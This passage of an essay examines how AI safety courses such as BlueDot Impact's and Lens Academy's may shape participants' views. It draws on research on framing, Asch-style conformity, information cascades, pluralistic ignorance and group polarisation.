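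But other prompts leave out the answers that a sceptic would want to give. Participants consider whether there are "years" or "months" to get things right, but not decades. They imagine a 2030 in which AI has caused a catastrophe and say what they wish they had started working on, then imagine one in which things are going "better than expected" and say what role they played. No prompt describes a 2030 in which AI turned out to matter less than people thought. This is understandable, because the exercise is for people planning a career in AI governance, who have mostly decided that the subject is important. But an undecided participant would find it hard to answer without writing as though they agreed.

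A curriculum can also supply an interpretation along with the facts. In BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, participants compare three leading models on several benchmarks, read an essay by Helen Toner, and use her distinction between uneven capabilities and slow progress to interpret the results. The distinction is sensible, but before participants have had much chance to think on their own about a model's failure at something easy, the essay has given them a reason not to take the failure as a sign of slow progress.

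Which readings are required also matters. For a topic on steering the race to AGI, BlueDot Impact required three pieces in spring 2026, including one arguing that it is practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically. "The Intelligence Age", an optimistic essay by Sam Altman, who runs such a company, was optional. When BlueDot interviewed people who had finished the main part of an earlier course, almost all had done nearly all the required readings, but few had done the optional ones. If that still holds, most participants read the criticism but not Altman's essay. The required readings weren't all on one side, though. "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI", which was also required, is wary of the centralised control that some people worried about AI favour.

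Some framing happens before the course begins. BlueDot Impact addresses its AGI Strategy page to people who don't think the builders of AGI have a serious plan for making it go well, and tells them they will leave with an opinion on which threats matter. The page quotes four leaders, from Anthropic, the European Commission, Google and the White House, who all describe AI as either extremely powerful or a cause for concern. People who disagree with them can still apply, but they will know the course's outlook beforehand.

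### Discussing a shared reading list

Discussion might correct a one-sided reading list, since participants can raise whatever it left out. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) tested this in *Framing and Deliberation*, using campaign finance reform in the United States. Their participants read one of two versions of a newspaper article about limits on political money. One emphasised that limits would restrict free speech, and the other that they would reduce the power of special interests.

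Druckman and Nelson randomly assigned some participants to give their opinions without talking to anyone. Others talked about the issue in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same version of the article, and in others some members had read one version and some had read the other.

Without discussion, participants who had read about special interests supported reform more than those who had read about free speech. This difference remained after discussion in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions.

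Everyone in a cohort prepares from the same list, so a cohort resembles the groups that had all read the same version. When a cohort agrees after two hours that the week's argument holds up, part of the reason may be that none of the participants has read the best reply to it. The facilitator may well know the reply but may be reluctant to bring it up if they are trying not to give opinions.

The effect may be smaller in cohorts than in the experiment. Participants in Druckman and Nelson's study read a single article with a single emphasis, while a week of an AI safety course contains several readings whose authors often disagree. Many of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed about its June 2024 course had also looked for other resources online and talked about them at the start of sessions. Participants who work in law, medicine or software also know things that aren't on any AI safety reading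 list.

However, variety in what participants read only helps if it includes opposing views about the danger. In the spring version of AGI Strategy, one participant might have prepared pandemics and another power concentration. They would have had plenty to tell each other, but both would have been studying a way AI could go badly. A mixed group in Druckman and Nelson's sense would need someone who had read a good case that the danger is small.

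Framing effects can also be short-lived. Druckman and Nelson questioned participants again ten days later, and the effect of the article had faded. The effect of one week's readings may fade just as quickly. But a course lasts for weeks, and its organisers can return to the same considerations in every session, so the effect of one article is a poor guide to the effect of a whole curriculum.

### A course based on one book

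Lens Academy standardizes its material more than BlueDot does. Its six-week introductory course is based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

Lens Academy's founder, Luc Brinkman, said in reply to a participant's essay, *Reflections on Lens Academy*, that the book isn't perfect but makes a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of AI takeover. Brinkman expects to add other resources. *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, Lens Academy's announcement of the course, explains the choice of book more fully. While building an earlier course, the team found few good, easy-to-understand resources for most of what they wanted to teach, and the best were often chapters of this book. They also think the book is unusually good at getting newcomers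 to care about the alignment problem. They hope that if enough people read it, the public will push for a global pause on developing superintelligence.

There is little evidence that the book persuades readers. It consists of one trial book club, which a member of the team thought went remarkably well, and several applicants to an AI safety advice programme who mentioned the book. These applicants are not a fair sample of the book's readers.

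The team also says that the book is much less convincing to people who already know the field. They say this is because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for a general audience, relying on parables and analogies and not going deeply into the evidence. They add that insiders may be anchored by knowing that its pessimism is a minority view in AI safety. That could well be right, but Lens's observations would also fit if the argument had gaps that only informed readers notice. In that case, the book's success with newcomers would be a reason for caution.

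Lens is at least open about what it is doing. Nobody could start a course on a book with that title and be surprised by its position, whereas a slight tilt in a broad curriculum is much harder for a newcomer to spot. *Reflections on Lens Academy* reports that participants also had to say which claims they doubted and what assumptions they noticed, and that they shared outside papers and kept arguing for days after meetings. The essay praises the single book for giving the discussions a shared reference point. Its author thought AI safety was important before joining, so the essay can't show how the course affects someone who doesn't.

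Lens Academy made its teaching narrow because its founders think people leave broader courses unable to explain why alignment is hard. They want to measure whether students can explain and apply a concept, which is a better test of learning than counting completed readings. However, a student can explain an argument well and still think it is wrong. It is unclear whether the founders would count that as a success, since the course aims for students to understand "why this might end everything".

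### What participants thought of the balance

Participants in BlueDot Impact's June 2024 alignment course disagreed about its balance. Some interviewees told BlueDot that the course spent too long on near-term risks, which could mislead people about how much was at stake. The same number said it spent too long on long-term risks, some of which sounded like science fiction to them, and that near-term risks deserved more attention because they were closer and better researched. One interviewee thought the course was too positive about AI, and another thought it was too negative.

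Whether complaints cancel out depends on who joined the course, so the fact that they did here doesn't show that BlueDot got the balance about right. These interviewees had all stayed to the end of the main part of the course. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so the count leaves out anyone who left because they found the whole subject unconvincing.

Interviewees agreed more about the activities. Most said one of their favourites was voting on statements and then discussing them in pairs, because it gave them time to work out a position and argue it with someone who disagreed. They also liked facilitators who challenged them to think critically. BlueDot's example is "Yes that's what the companies are saying - but do you think it's actually true?" This is a good question, but it invites doubt about AI companies in particular. A facilitator who never asked the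 same question about AI safety researchers would steer the group without stating an opinion.

Some people who took an earlier version of the course wanted it to include more opposing arguments. Clifford (2023), in *Thread*, asked on the EA Forum for reflections from alumni of AGI Safety Fundamentals. One wished the course had included more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had changed the curriculum to add some. Another had hoped for more arguments both for and against AI being an existential risk, and wrote that there was little of either, so the course "didn't change my mind much".

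That second comment suggests that a one-sided curriculum doesn't always pull people towards its side. The course apparently took the main argument for granted and went on to solutions, so this participant found no new reason to be persuaded. The same omission might persuade people who are less sure of their own views, because they could take it as a sign that experts had settled the matter. Only a handful of people commented, all on a forum for effective altruists, so the comments can't establish which reaction is more common.

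### Selection and false balance

Organisers accused of bias can fairly reply that any reading list favours some views. Participants in AGI Strategy have about 15 hours for reading and writing, which is too little to cover every view about AI. Adding a sceptic who thinks AGI is far away leaves less room for a critic who cares about present harms, and the two may agree on very little.

Equal time can also misrepresent the evidence. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, examined 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so these articles gave readers a false picture of the science.

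How much this helps an AI safety course depends on the question. Researchers have documented many AI systems that pursued something other than what their developers wanted, and a course that spent half its time denying this would repeat the newspapers' mistake. But informed people disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, as Rosenberg and colleagues found. Because there is no consensus to distort, the objection to false balance doesn't justify leaving out the better arguments for a low estimate.

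Some organisers teach the disagreement about AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a Harvard course organised around three rival communities, including accelerationists, who expect AI to improve human life dramatically. This approach suits people who want to understand the debate. It would be less useful to someone who has already decided to work on AI safety and needs to learn how, and many of BlueDot's participants are in that position.

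Telling participants how the organisers chose the material takes less work. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, explains in its *AI Futurism Reading List* that it chose topics because they matter for modelling AI risk or are relevant to its own work. The first week's questions are about when and how quickly powerful AIs will arrive, not whether they will, but a reader who knows the criteria can see why. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* assigns Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in the first week and warns participants that not everyone in the field shares the book's views. The course also includes "Democratising Risk", a paper by critics of the field, which gives participants an opposing view to draw on in the discussion.

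## The visible views of other participants

Even with a neutral facilitator and a balanced reading list, participants can influence one another just by showing what they think. Nobody appears to have isolated this effect in an AI safety cohort. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students judged the lengths of lines, and the rest comes from a few experiments on political opinions.

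### Asch's line experiments

Deutsch and Gerard adapted their line-matching task from work by the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes his main experiment, in which 123 male students each joined a group of seven to nine people and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members were all accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

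Against a unanimous group, the students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those rounds. Students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's were wrong 0.7% of the time. Of the students who faced the group, 24% never went along with it, while 27% did so on at least eight of the 12 rounds.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reports what the students said in interviews afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or thought that disagreeing revealed some defect in themselves that they had to hide, which is closer to normative influence. Many suspected that the rest of the group were "sheep" copying whoever answered first, but still went along. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that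 ask participants how much their group influenced them.

These interviews show that some of the students were only complying, which also limits what we can learn about beliefs from the experiment. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* notes this limit too.

In a version with 36 misleading rounds, 19 students went along with the group about as often at the end as at the beginning, and nobody who resisted for the first eight rounds gave in later. This was a single session, so it is weak evidence about what happens over weeks of meetings.

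### The effect of one dissenter

Asch also varied the size of the opposing group. One person who disagreed with the student had almost no effect. Students made errors 13.6% of the time against two people and 31.8% against three, and adding more people made little difference. A cohort of eight is therefore large enough for this sort of pressure.

Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the group gave correct answers, students made a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, in groups where an accomplice chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice. If this carries over to cohorts, a participant who insists that AGI is impossible could make it easier for someone else to say that it is forty years away, even if nobody finds the first person convincing.

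Losing an ally could undo the benefit. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the students began to yield about as often as if they had never had an ally. When the ally instead left for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. By analogy, the remaining doubters in a cohort might find it harder to speak up after its main sceptic has changed sides than after the sceptic has dropped out. But sceptics in a cohort who change their minds usually explain why, and the others may be right to be persuaded.

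### Private answers

Asch had 14 students write down their answers while the accomplices went on speaking aloud. These students were wrong 12.5% of the time, about a third of the usual rate. All but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so the answers weren't fully private. The students had also supposedly arrived too late to take part like everyone else, so some of the improvement may have come from feeling less pressure as partial outsiders rather than from privacy.

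Later research gives less reason to think that privacy helps. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a close variant. On average, people went along with the majority 29% of the time, or 25% in the strictest replications. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in studies where the majority couldn't learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference.

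The studies differed in many other ways that could have hidden an effect, so this doesn't refute Asch. But a result from 14 students isn't very solid, and Deutsch and Gerard's partitions reduced errors only modestly. Privacy probably helps, though by less than Asch's figures suggest. It can't do much about informational influence if people hear everyone else's answers before writing down their own.

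Bond and Smith also found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it was higher in countries whose cultures emphasize the group over the individual. Asch's 36.8% is therefore probably too high for American students today. A BlueDot video call, which may include people from several continents, doesn't closely match any of these samples.

### Political opinions

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line-judgment experiment in Bern and then used the same method with political opinions. They analysed the answers of 202 students, each of whom sat with five accomplices. When judging lines, students who were offered no reward went along with wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 25% for students randomly chosen to receive one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

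The groups then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and the accomplices all gave the same answer to each one. Whether a student heard them say yes or no to a particular question was random.

| Should these have more power or freedom in Switzerland? | Students saying yes when the group said yes | Students saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
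| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

On average, students were 38 percentage points more likely to say yes when the accomplices said yes than when they said no. This large difference combines two effects, because the accomplices pushed one group towards yes and the other towards no. Franzen and Mader had no third group that answered alone, so they couldn't measure how many students each push moved. If the two pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19% of students.

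Franzen and Mader didn't ask for the political opinions again in private, so the students may have gone along with the others without changing their minds. They also point out that students might rarely have thought about these questions, and that stronger opinions could be harder to shift. Many newcomers to AI safety are in much the same position, since someone who first heard of compute limits a few days before a call is unlikely to have a firm view about them.

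An older study by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader summarise, did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people who answered anonymously but under group pressure. The samples were small (40 and 50 people), but the result fits the suspicion that anonymity doesn't protect people much once they know what the majority thinks.

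Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, came closer to the conditions of a cohort by letting people talk. Some of their 58 participants discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed their opinion. Of those who only read information that contradicted their opinion, 8% changed it. People in the discussion heard arguments and also learned where others stood, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The result is still some reason to think that a cohort's meetings may change participants' opinions more than the same amount of reading would.

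### How closely a cohort resembles these groups

Asch's accomplices were unanimous because he had told them what to say. Most cohorts contain some disagreement, and in the line experiments a single dissenter removed most of the conformity. But on some questions a cohort could be unanimous without instructions. People who sign up for a course on AI safety mostly think the subject deserves attention, so a lone participant who doubts this could easily face seven people who don't.

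Otherwise, cohorts differ from Asch's groups in much the same ways as from Deutsch and Gerard's. Cohort participants can ask for reasons, so someone who defends a prediction badly could leave the others less convinced than before.

On the other hand, participants can't check the answer for themselves, which probably makes them rely more on their peers. Bond and Smith found that American students conformed more when the lines were closer in length and harder to tell apart, but this pattern wasn't significant once they included other countries.

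It's unclear how much getting to know one another affects whether cohort members conform. At one of Asch's three colleges, the accomplices were often acquaintances or friends of the student, and students there conformed about as often as at the other two. Bond and Smith found little difference between friends and strangers in the American studies, but they cite a Japanese study in which people conformed much more to friends.

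Seeing the others as part of one's own group may matter more than knowing them. In the American studies, people conformed less when the majority came from a group they didn't belong to. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina with a similar result. A participant who hopes to join the AI safety field would probably see the rest of the cohort as part of their group, while one who came out of curiosity might not. If so, visible opinions would most influence the people who are most likely to stay.

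### A shared voting table

Suppose eight participants vote on a yes-or-no question by filling in a shared table, one after another, with their names beside their votes. The question has a right answer that none of them can check. Each person's private judgement is right 60% of the time, and the judgements are independent. Everyone treats the earlier votes as evidence and goes with their own judgement if the evidence is evenly balanced.

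The first two people are both wrong in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). The third person then sees two votes for the wrong answer and copies them, even if their own judgement favours the right one, because it is one judgement against two that are equally reliable. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's vote, which would have been the same whatever the third privately thought. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and copies too, as does everyone after them, so all eight votes are wrong.

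Economists call this an information cascade. Each person who copies is making the best use of what they can see, so a cascade doesn't require anyone to be timid or irrational. It can also start from two correct votes, which happens in 36% of cases. In the remaining 48%, the first two people disagree, their votes cancel out, and the third and fourth people are in the position the first two were in.

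The outcome is different if the table hides all the votes until everyone has finished.

| Result of the vote | Visible, one after another | Hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| All eight right | 36% | 1.7% |
| All eight wrong | 16% | 0.07% |
| Majority right, including all eight | 66% | 59% |
| Tie | 5% | 23% |
| Majority wrong, including all eight | 29% | 17% |

Visible voting makes the group only slightly less accurate. If a coin toss settles ties, the group is right 68% of the time when votes are visible and 71% when they are hidden. The eighth person does better by seeing the other votes, and is right 68% of the time instead of 60%.

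Seeing each other's votes makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Eight independent votes for the same answer would be right 96% of the time. When the votes are visible, a unanimous table is right only 69% of the time, because it contains just two independent judgements. Visibility also raises the share of cases in which the group is unanimous from under 2% to 52%. A participant who treats these votes as independent will leave the call much too confident.

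Cascades are fragile. If the third person's judgement were right 70% of the time instead of 60%, they would have slightly more reason to trust it than the first two votes, and could break the pattern. People may also favour their own opinions more than this example assumes. The opposite can happen too. Many of Asch's students suspected that the majority were copying one another but still didn't discount its answers.

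Even if votes are hidden, participants' judgements aren't fully independent, because they have all done the same readings. If an article misleads most of its readers in the same way, most of the hidden votes will agree and be wrong.

BlueDot's 2024 voting exercise was less orderly than this example. The table showed names, but people didn't have to vote in a fixed order and had little time to study it. The discussion in pairs that followed also gave them some reason to disagree. Nobody seems to have compared the results with those of a hidden vote, though any course with a few dozen cohorts could do so.

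### Doubts that nobody mentions

In a cascade, people come to believe what the group seems to believe. A group can also look united when most of its members privately doubt something but each thinks the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. For example, a lecturer asks whether there are any questions after a lecture that nobody has understood. Each student assumes from the others' silence that they understood it, and stays silent too.

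People keep this going by self-silencing, or holding back what they think to avoid embarrassment or disapproval. Suppose that five members of a cohort of eight find the week's argument for catastrophe weak, while the other three find it convincing and say so. If the five say nothing and take each other's silence for agreement, each will conclude that they are outnumbered seven to one, even though they are in the majority.

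A secret ballot would expose pluralistic ignorance, because the five doubters would vote as they really think. But it might change nothing after a cascade, since people who took the earlier votes as evidence would sincerely vote the same way again.

In a machine learning department where worrying about AI catastrophe seems naive, five worried people could keep quiet for the same reasons, so these effects don't push groups towards alarm in particular.

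### Comfort in speaking

The organisers of the summer 2021 programme surveyed participants on whether they had felt comfortable contributing to the weekly discussions. About 83% of respondents said yes, about 11% said "kind of", and about 2% said no. Reasons for discomfort included knowing less than the others, being more junior, having no strong opinion on the week's topic, and speaking a different first language.

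These answers come from an AI safety course, and they suggest that most participants don't sit through the meetings in fear. The organisers grouped people with similar knowledge, which may have helped. However, only 83 of the 168 participants responded, and people who felt uncomfortable were probably more likely to drop out or ignore the survey. The organisers reported that a few cohorts had gradually lost all their participants.

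The question also asked about contributing, which is easier than disagreeing. A participant could have been comfortable summarising a reading or asking what a term meant, and still never have said that they found the main argument unconvincing. The reasons people gave were mostly about status and knowledge, not holding an unpopular view. This could mean that unpopular views weren't a problem, or that the people who held them had no trouble talking about other things.

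The organisers also thought that peers made the subject easier to take seriously. One benefit of the programme they listed was the feeling that AI risk is a concern of real people whom participants have met and like, rather than a crazy idea from science fiction. Several participants had told them the same.

There is a good case for counting this as a benefit. Someone who gets past the reaction that AI risk sounds like science fiction can start to consider the real arguments, and it is useful to learn that sensible people take a subject seriously. But the participants had all applied to a course on AI safety, which the organisers had advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism groups. Anyone joining should expect to meet several likeable people who worry about AI, whether or not the worry is justified. Liking them is a reason to hear them out, but it doesn't make them more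 likely to be right.

### Two first-person accounts

In 2022, a Finnish data scientist wrote an essay about trying and failing to form an opinion on AI safety. She had a master's degree in data science and several years' experience building machine learning systems, and she helped run Finland's effective altruism group. She had read two of the best-known books on AI risk, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, before joining a later round of the course that began in Cambridge.

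She said little in the first few meetings, then became more talkative, which must have looked like growing confidence. But after each meeting she felt relieved that the others hadn't noticed anything. She realised that she had been taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself who used the field's slang, referred to the right readings and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. What she learned in discussions changed this version's views but not her own intuitions.

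She complied in an unusual way, by pretending to be at ease with the subject more than by pretending to hold a particular belief. The pretence made it harder for her to make up her mind either way. If she had answered a survey about comfort in speaking, she might well have been among the 83%.

Much of the pressure seems to have come from her own expectations. When she asked her friends in the movement whether they would still be her friends if she decided that AI risk wasn't important, they said yes, and added that plenty of people had vague opinions about it. She had also worried about admitting that she disliked *Superintelligence*. This was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, and it ended when the person who had designed the course replied to her essay that they didn't find either book very persuasive.

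Her essay also gives an example of influence towards scepticism. She knew about machine learning, and an acquaintance had become less worried about AI because she didn't seem to think the risk was important. At the time she hadn't studied the arguments closely and was avoiding the question, so the acquaintance had mistaken her lack of an opinion for an expert's judgement.

The second account is by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, who resigned and published a critique of such groups. Three months after discovering the movement through an introductory fellowship, the author went on a retreat for organisers. People there discussed many unfamiliar ideas, and the author mostly nodded and said they made sense. Almost everyone there said AI safety was the most important cause, and the author went home convinced. Some months later, after reading critics of the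 movement, the author decided that this had been a mistake.

According to the author, people in the movement were pleased to hear that a newcomer cared about AI safety and never asked why, but a newcomer who didn't care had to explain. If that is common, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, and a cohort could drift towards agreement even if nobody disapproved of those who disagreed. But a retreat is much more intense than a weekly meeting. The author spent several days among strangers with no time to read opposing arguments, while participants in most cohorts go home and have a week to think.

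The critique also describes a fellowship that the author later led. In the final week, the author asked five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, and the author took their answers as a sign that something had gone wrong.

Commenters objected that two out of five is poor evidence of groupthink, and they were right, because strong pressure to agree should have produced more agreement. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. The author had partly anticipated this by saying that unconventional conclusions need more support than conventional ones. The commenter replied that this just means deferring to society, whose priorities may not have come from careful thought either.

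Some commenters shared the author's worry. One had felt social pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI, and feared that they would hold very different views among different people. The same commenter wrote that leading researchers are often much less certain than the mood of the movement suggests. If so, newcomers who try to fit in may be conforming to a stronger consensus than exists among the people they look up to.

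Both writers published these accounts because they were unhappy with what had happened to them, and people content with their cohorts had less reason to write. The essays are good evidence that people can hide their doubts, or adopt a view because everyone around them seems to hold it, but not of how often either happens. The critic suspected that they had overestimated facilitators' influence, since the people who became most involved had usually arrived with similar views.

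One commenter suggested that a better test than participants' backgrounds was whether they could explain their beliefs in their own words or only repeat phrases they had heard. This would identify someone who had copied a conclusion without understanding it, but it might have missed the Finnish data scientist, who could discuss the arguments fluently and still didn't know whether she believed them.

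## The arguments exchanged in discussion

A participant who feels no pressure to agree can still leave a discussion with a new opinion because somebody gave them a reason they hadn't thought of. Most people would call this learning, and courses hope for it. But the reasons that come up depend on who is in the group and what they have read, so even an honest exchange of arguments can push a cohort in one direction. Researchers have run experiments on this in laboratories, science lectures and public meetings about politics, but none in an AI safety cohort.

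In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory, which treats a person's opinion as the balance of the arguments they can bring to mind. In a discussion, people hear arguments that are new to them. If most of the group leaned one way beforehand, most of the new arguments will probably favour that side, and the average opinion will move further in the same direction, a shift called group polarisation.

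Suppose three people each think there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Each then finds one piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if it will, which should raise their estimate to 67%. If the three pieces of evidence are independent and they share them, the odds become eight to one, and all three people should move to 89%. They reach this higher estimate without deferring to anyone and, given what they know, without making a mistake.

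But there might be two equally strong pieces of evidence on the other side that none of the three has seen. Someone who knew all five would be 67% confident, as the three were before they talked. So polarisation isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning, but it misleads people when the group's arguments are a lopsided sample of the arguments that exist.

The main rival theory is social comparison. People like to seem at least as committed as others to whatever the group values, so when they find others agree with them, they go a little further. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur argued that arguments alone could explain polarisation. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivated people to shift and arguments made the shift easier.

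One way to test the theories is to put two opposing camps in the same group. Social comparison could drive the camps further apart, whereas an exchange of arguments should bring them together, because each side hears arguments that are new to it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and the ordinary polarisation of the group as a whole was small by comparison. The camps converged less on more popular topics, perhaps because participants already knew the arguments.

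These results count against the version of social comparison in which people compare themselves with their own camp. They don't rule out social pressure in general, because a wish to get on with the whole group would also bring the camps together. Under either explanation, a cohort with several sceptics and several worried participants would probably converge.

### Arguments that everyone already knows

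Groups are not very good at pooling what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, but the four together had all the information, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

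In an AI safety cohort, one participant might know how long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid, another how slowly hospitals buy software, and a third how insurers treat untested machines. Each might regard their own example as a minor exception to the week's argument for rapid change. Together, the examples might make a good case for slower change, but only if all three participants mention theirs.

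Part of the problem is that an argument is more likely to come up when more people know it. If *n* people know an argument and each independently raises it with probability *p*, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.3, an argument that all eight members of a cohort know comes up 94% of the time, compared with 30% for an argument that only one member knows.

| Members who know the argument, out of eight | Chance that it comes up | Average number of people who hear it for the first time |
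|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 51% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 66% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 76% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 94% | 0 |

Suppose the week's readings contain six arguments for taking a danger seriously, and six participants each know a different good counterargument from elsewhere. On average, 5.7 of the supporting arguments will come up but only 1.8 of the counterarguments. The discussion will make the supporting side look about three times as strong, even though the group knew six arguments for each side. In about one meeting in eight, participants won't hear any of the counterarguments.

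Persuasive arguments theory suggests that discussion partly counteracts a one-sided reading list, because an argument that everyone has already read can't give anyone a new reason. The last column of the table shows that arguments known to about three members reach the most new people. In this example, only the counterarguments are new to anyone, so discussion should shift the cohort's views slightly back from where the readings left them.

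There are several reasons to doubt that this happens reliably. Participants skim and forget, so some will hear an argument from the readings as if for the first time. If five of the eight took in each supporting argument, there would be about 15 first hearings of the six supporting arguments, compared with about 13 of the counterarguments. People may also be less willing to mention something nobody else has read, especially if the prompts are about the readings. If they raise such private counterarguments only a tenth of the time, the 13 first hearings fall to about four.

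Repeating familiar arguments can also influence people. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Attitudes became more extreme when people expressed them repeatedly, and this effect was larger in groups whose members repeated and used one another's arguments. A cohort that spends an hour restating the week's reading in its own words might therefore become more convinced without learning anything new. This is a difficulty for teachers because restating an idea in your own words is also a good way to understand it.

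A group that has pooled its information badly may also find it easier to agree. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs simulated groups whose members want different things. With limited information, these groups could reach a consensus where full information would have left them fundamentally divided. Cohort members aren't bargaining over conflicting interests, so the model fits them loosely at best. It is most relevant to questions such as whether to slow AI development, where participants who seem to agree might not have noticed how differently a policy would affect them.

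### Groups that became more extreme

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found group polarisation in political attitudes. French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew. According to EBSCO's summary, polarisation was likely when a subject involved people personally. Whether AI might kill everyone is surely such a subject for participants who are thinking about a career in AI safety.

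The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered group polarization regular enough to call it a law. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) attributes it to social influence and limited "argument pools", the two causes psychologists had debated. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries support the pattern.

The best-known political example is *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), which studied 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

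Both sets of groups discussed the same issues but moved in opposite directions, so the facts can't have pushed everyone the same way. Residents of at least one city moved away from what a fully informed person with their values would think, unless the two cities' values differed enough for both moves to make sense. The worry for cohorts is that equally sincere discussions could make a mostly concerned group more concerned and a mostly sceptical group more sceptical.

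However, the experiment's 63 participants made up only a handful of groups. In *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, Gastil (2018) also objects that the experiment lacked a trained facilitator, a diverse membership and a structured agenda, which are close to routine in organised public deliberation. AI safety cohorts normally have a facilitator and an agenda, but their membership is often less diverse than Gastil would want.

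### Groups that did not

Much of the evidence against a law of polarisation comes from Deliberative Polls. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and assign them at random to small groups. Each group discusses a policy with a moderator and questions experts who disagree with one another. Participants give their opinions in confidential questionnaires before and after the discussions.

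In *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?*, Farrar, Green and colleagues (2009) used three of these events to test whether people's opinions depend on who else is in their group. The experiments included 3,128 people in 330 groups, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences in the United States*. People were assigned to groups at random, so some groups happened to be more liberal or conservative than others. After a day of discussion, the group's initial opinion had a statistically significant influence on its members on only four of 34 questions. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual significance threshold.

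In some of the groups, organisers told everyone how each person had answered the survey. This made no difference to opinions, which is surprising given how strongly people conform in experiments like Asch's. Perhaps a full day of discussion, with briefings and experts, gives people better grounds for an opinion than a list of everyone's answers.

The experiments have two relevant limits. Random groups of about ten don't differ much from one another, so few of these can have been as one-sided as a group from Boulder. Farrar and colleagues also tested only for differences between groups. If the briefing materials had moved every group equally far in the same direction, their test would have found no effect of composition. All the cohorts on a course share a curriculum, so a shift shared by every group is the kind of influence one would want to detect.

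*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) measured polarisation, homogenisation and domination in 21 Deliberative Polls from several countries. Homogenisation means that members' views move closer together, whatever happens to the average. Domination means that the group's average moves towards the initial views of its socially advantaged members (men and people with more money or education).

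A hypothetical example shows how polarisation differs from homogenisation. Eight people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 1, answering 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.15. If everyone's rating rises by 0.1, the average becomes 0.75 and the spread stays the same, so the group has polarised without homogenising. If everyone instead moves halfway towards the average, the spread falls to 0.075 and the average stays at 0.65, so the group has only homogenised. A survey that reported only the average would not show this second change.

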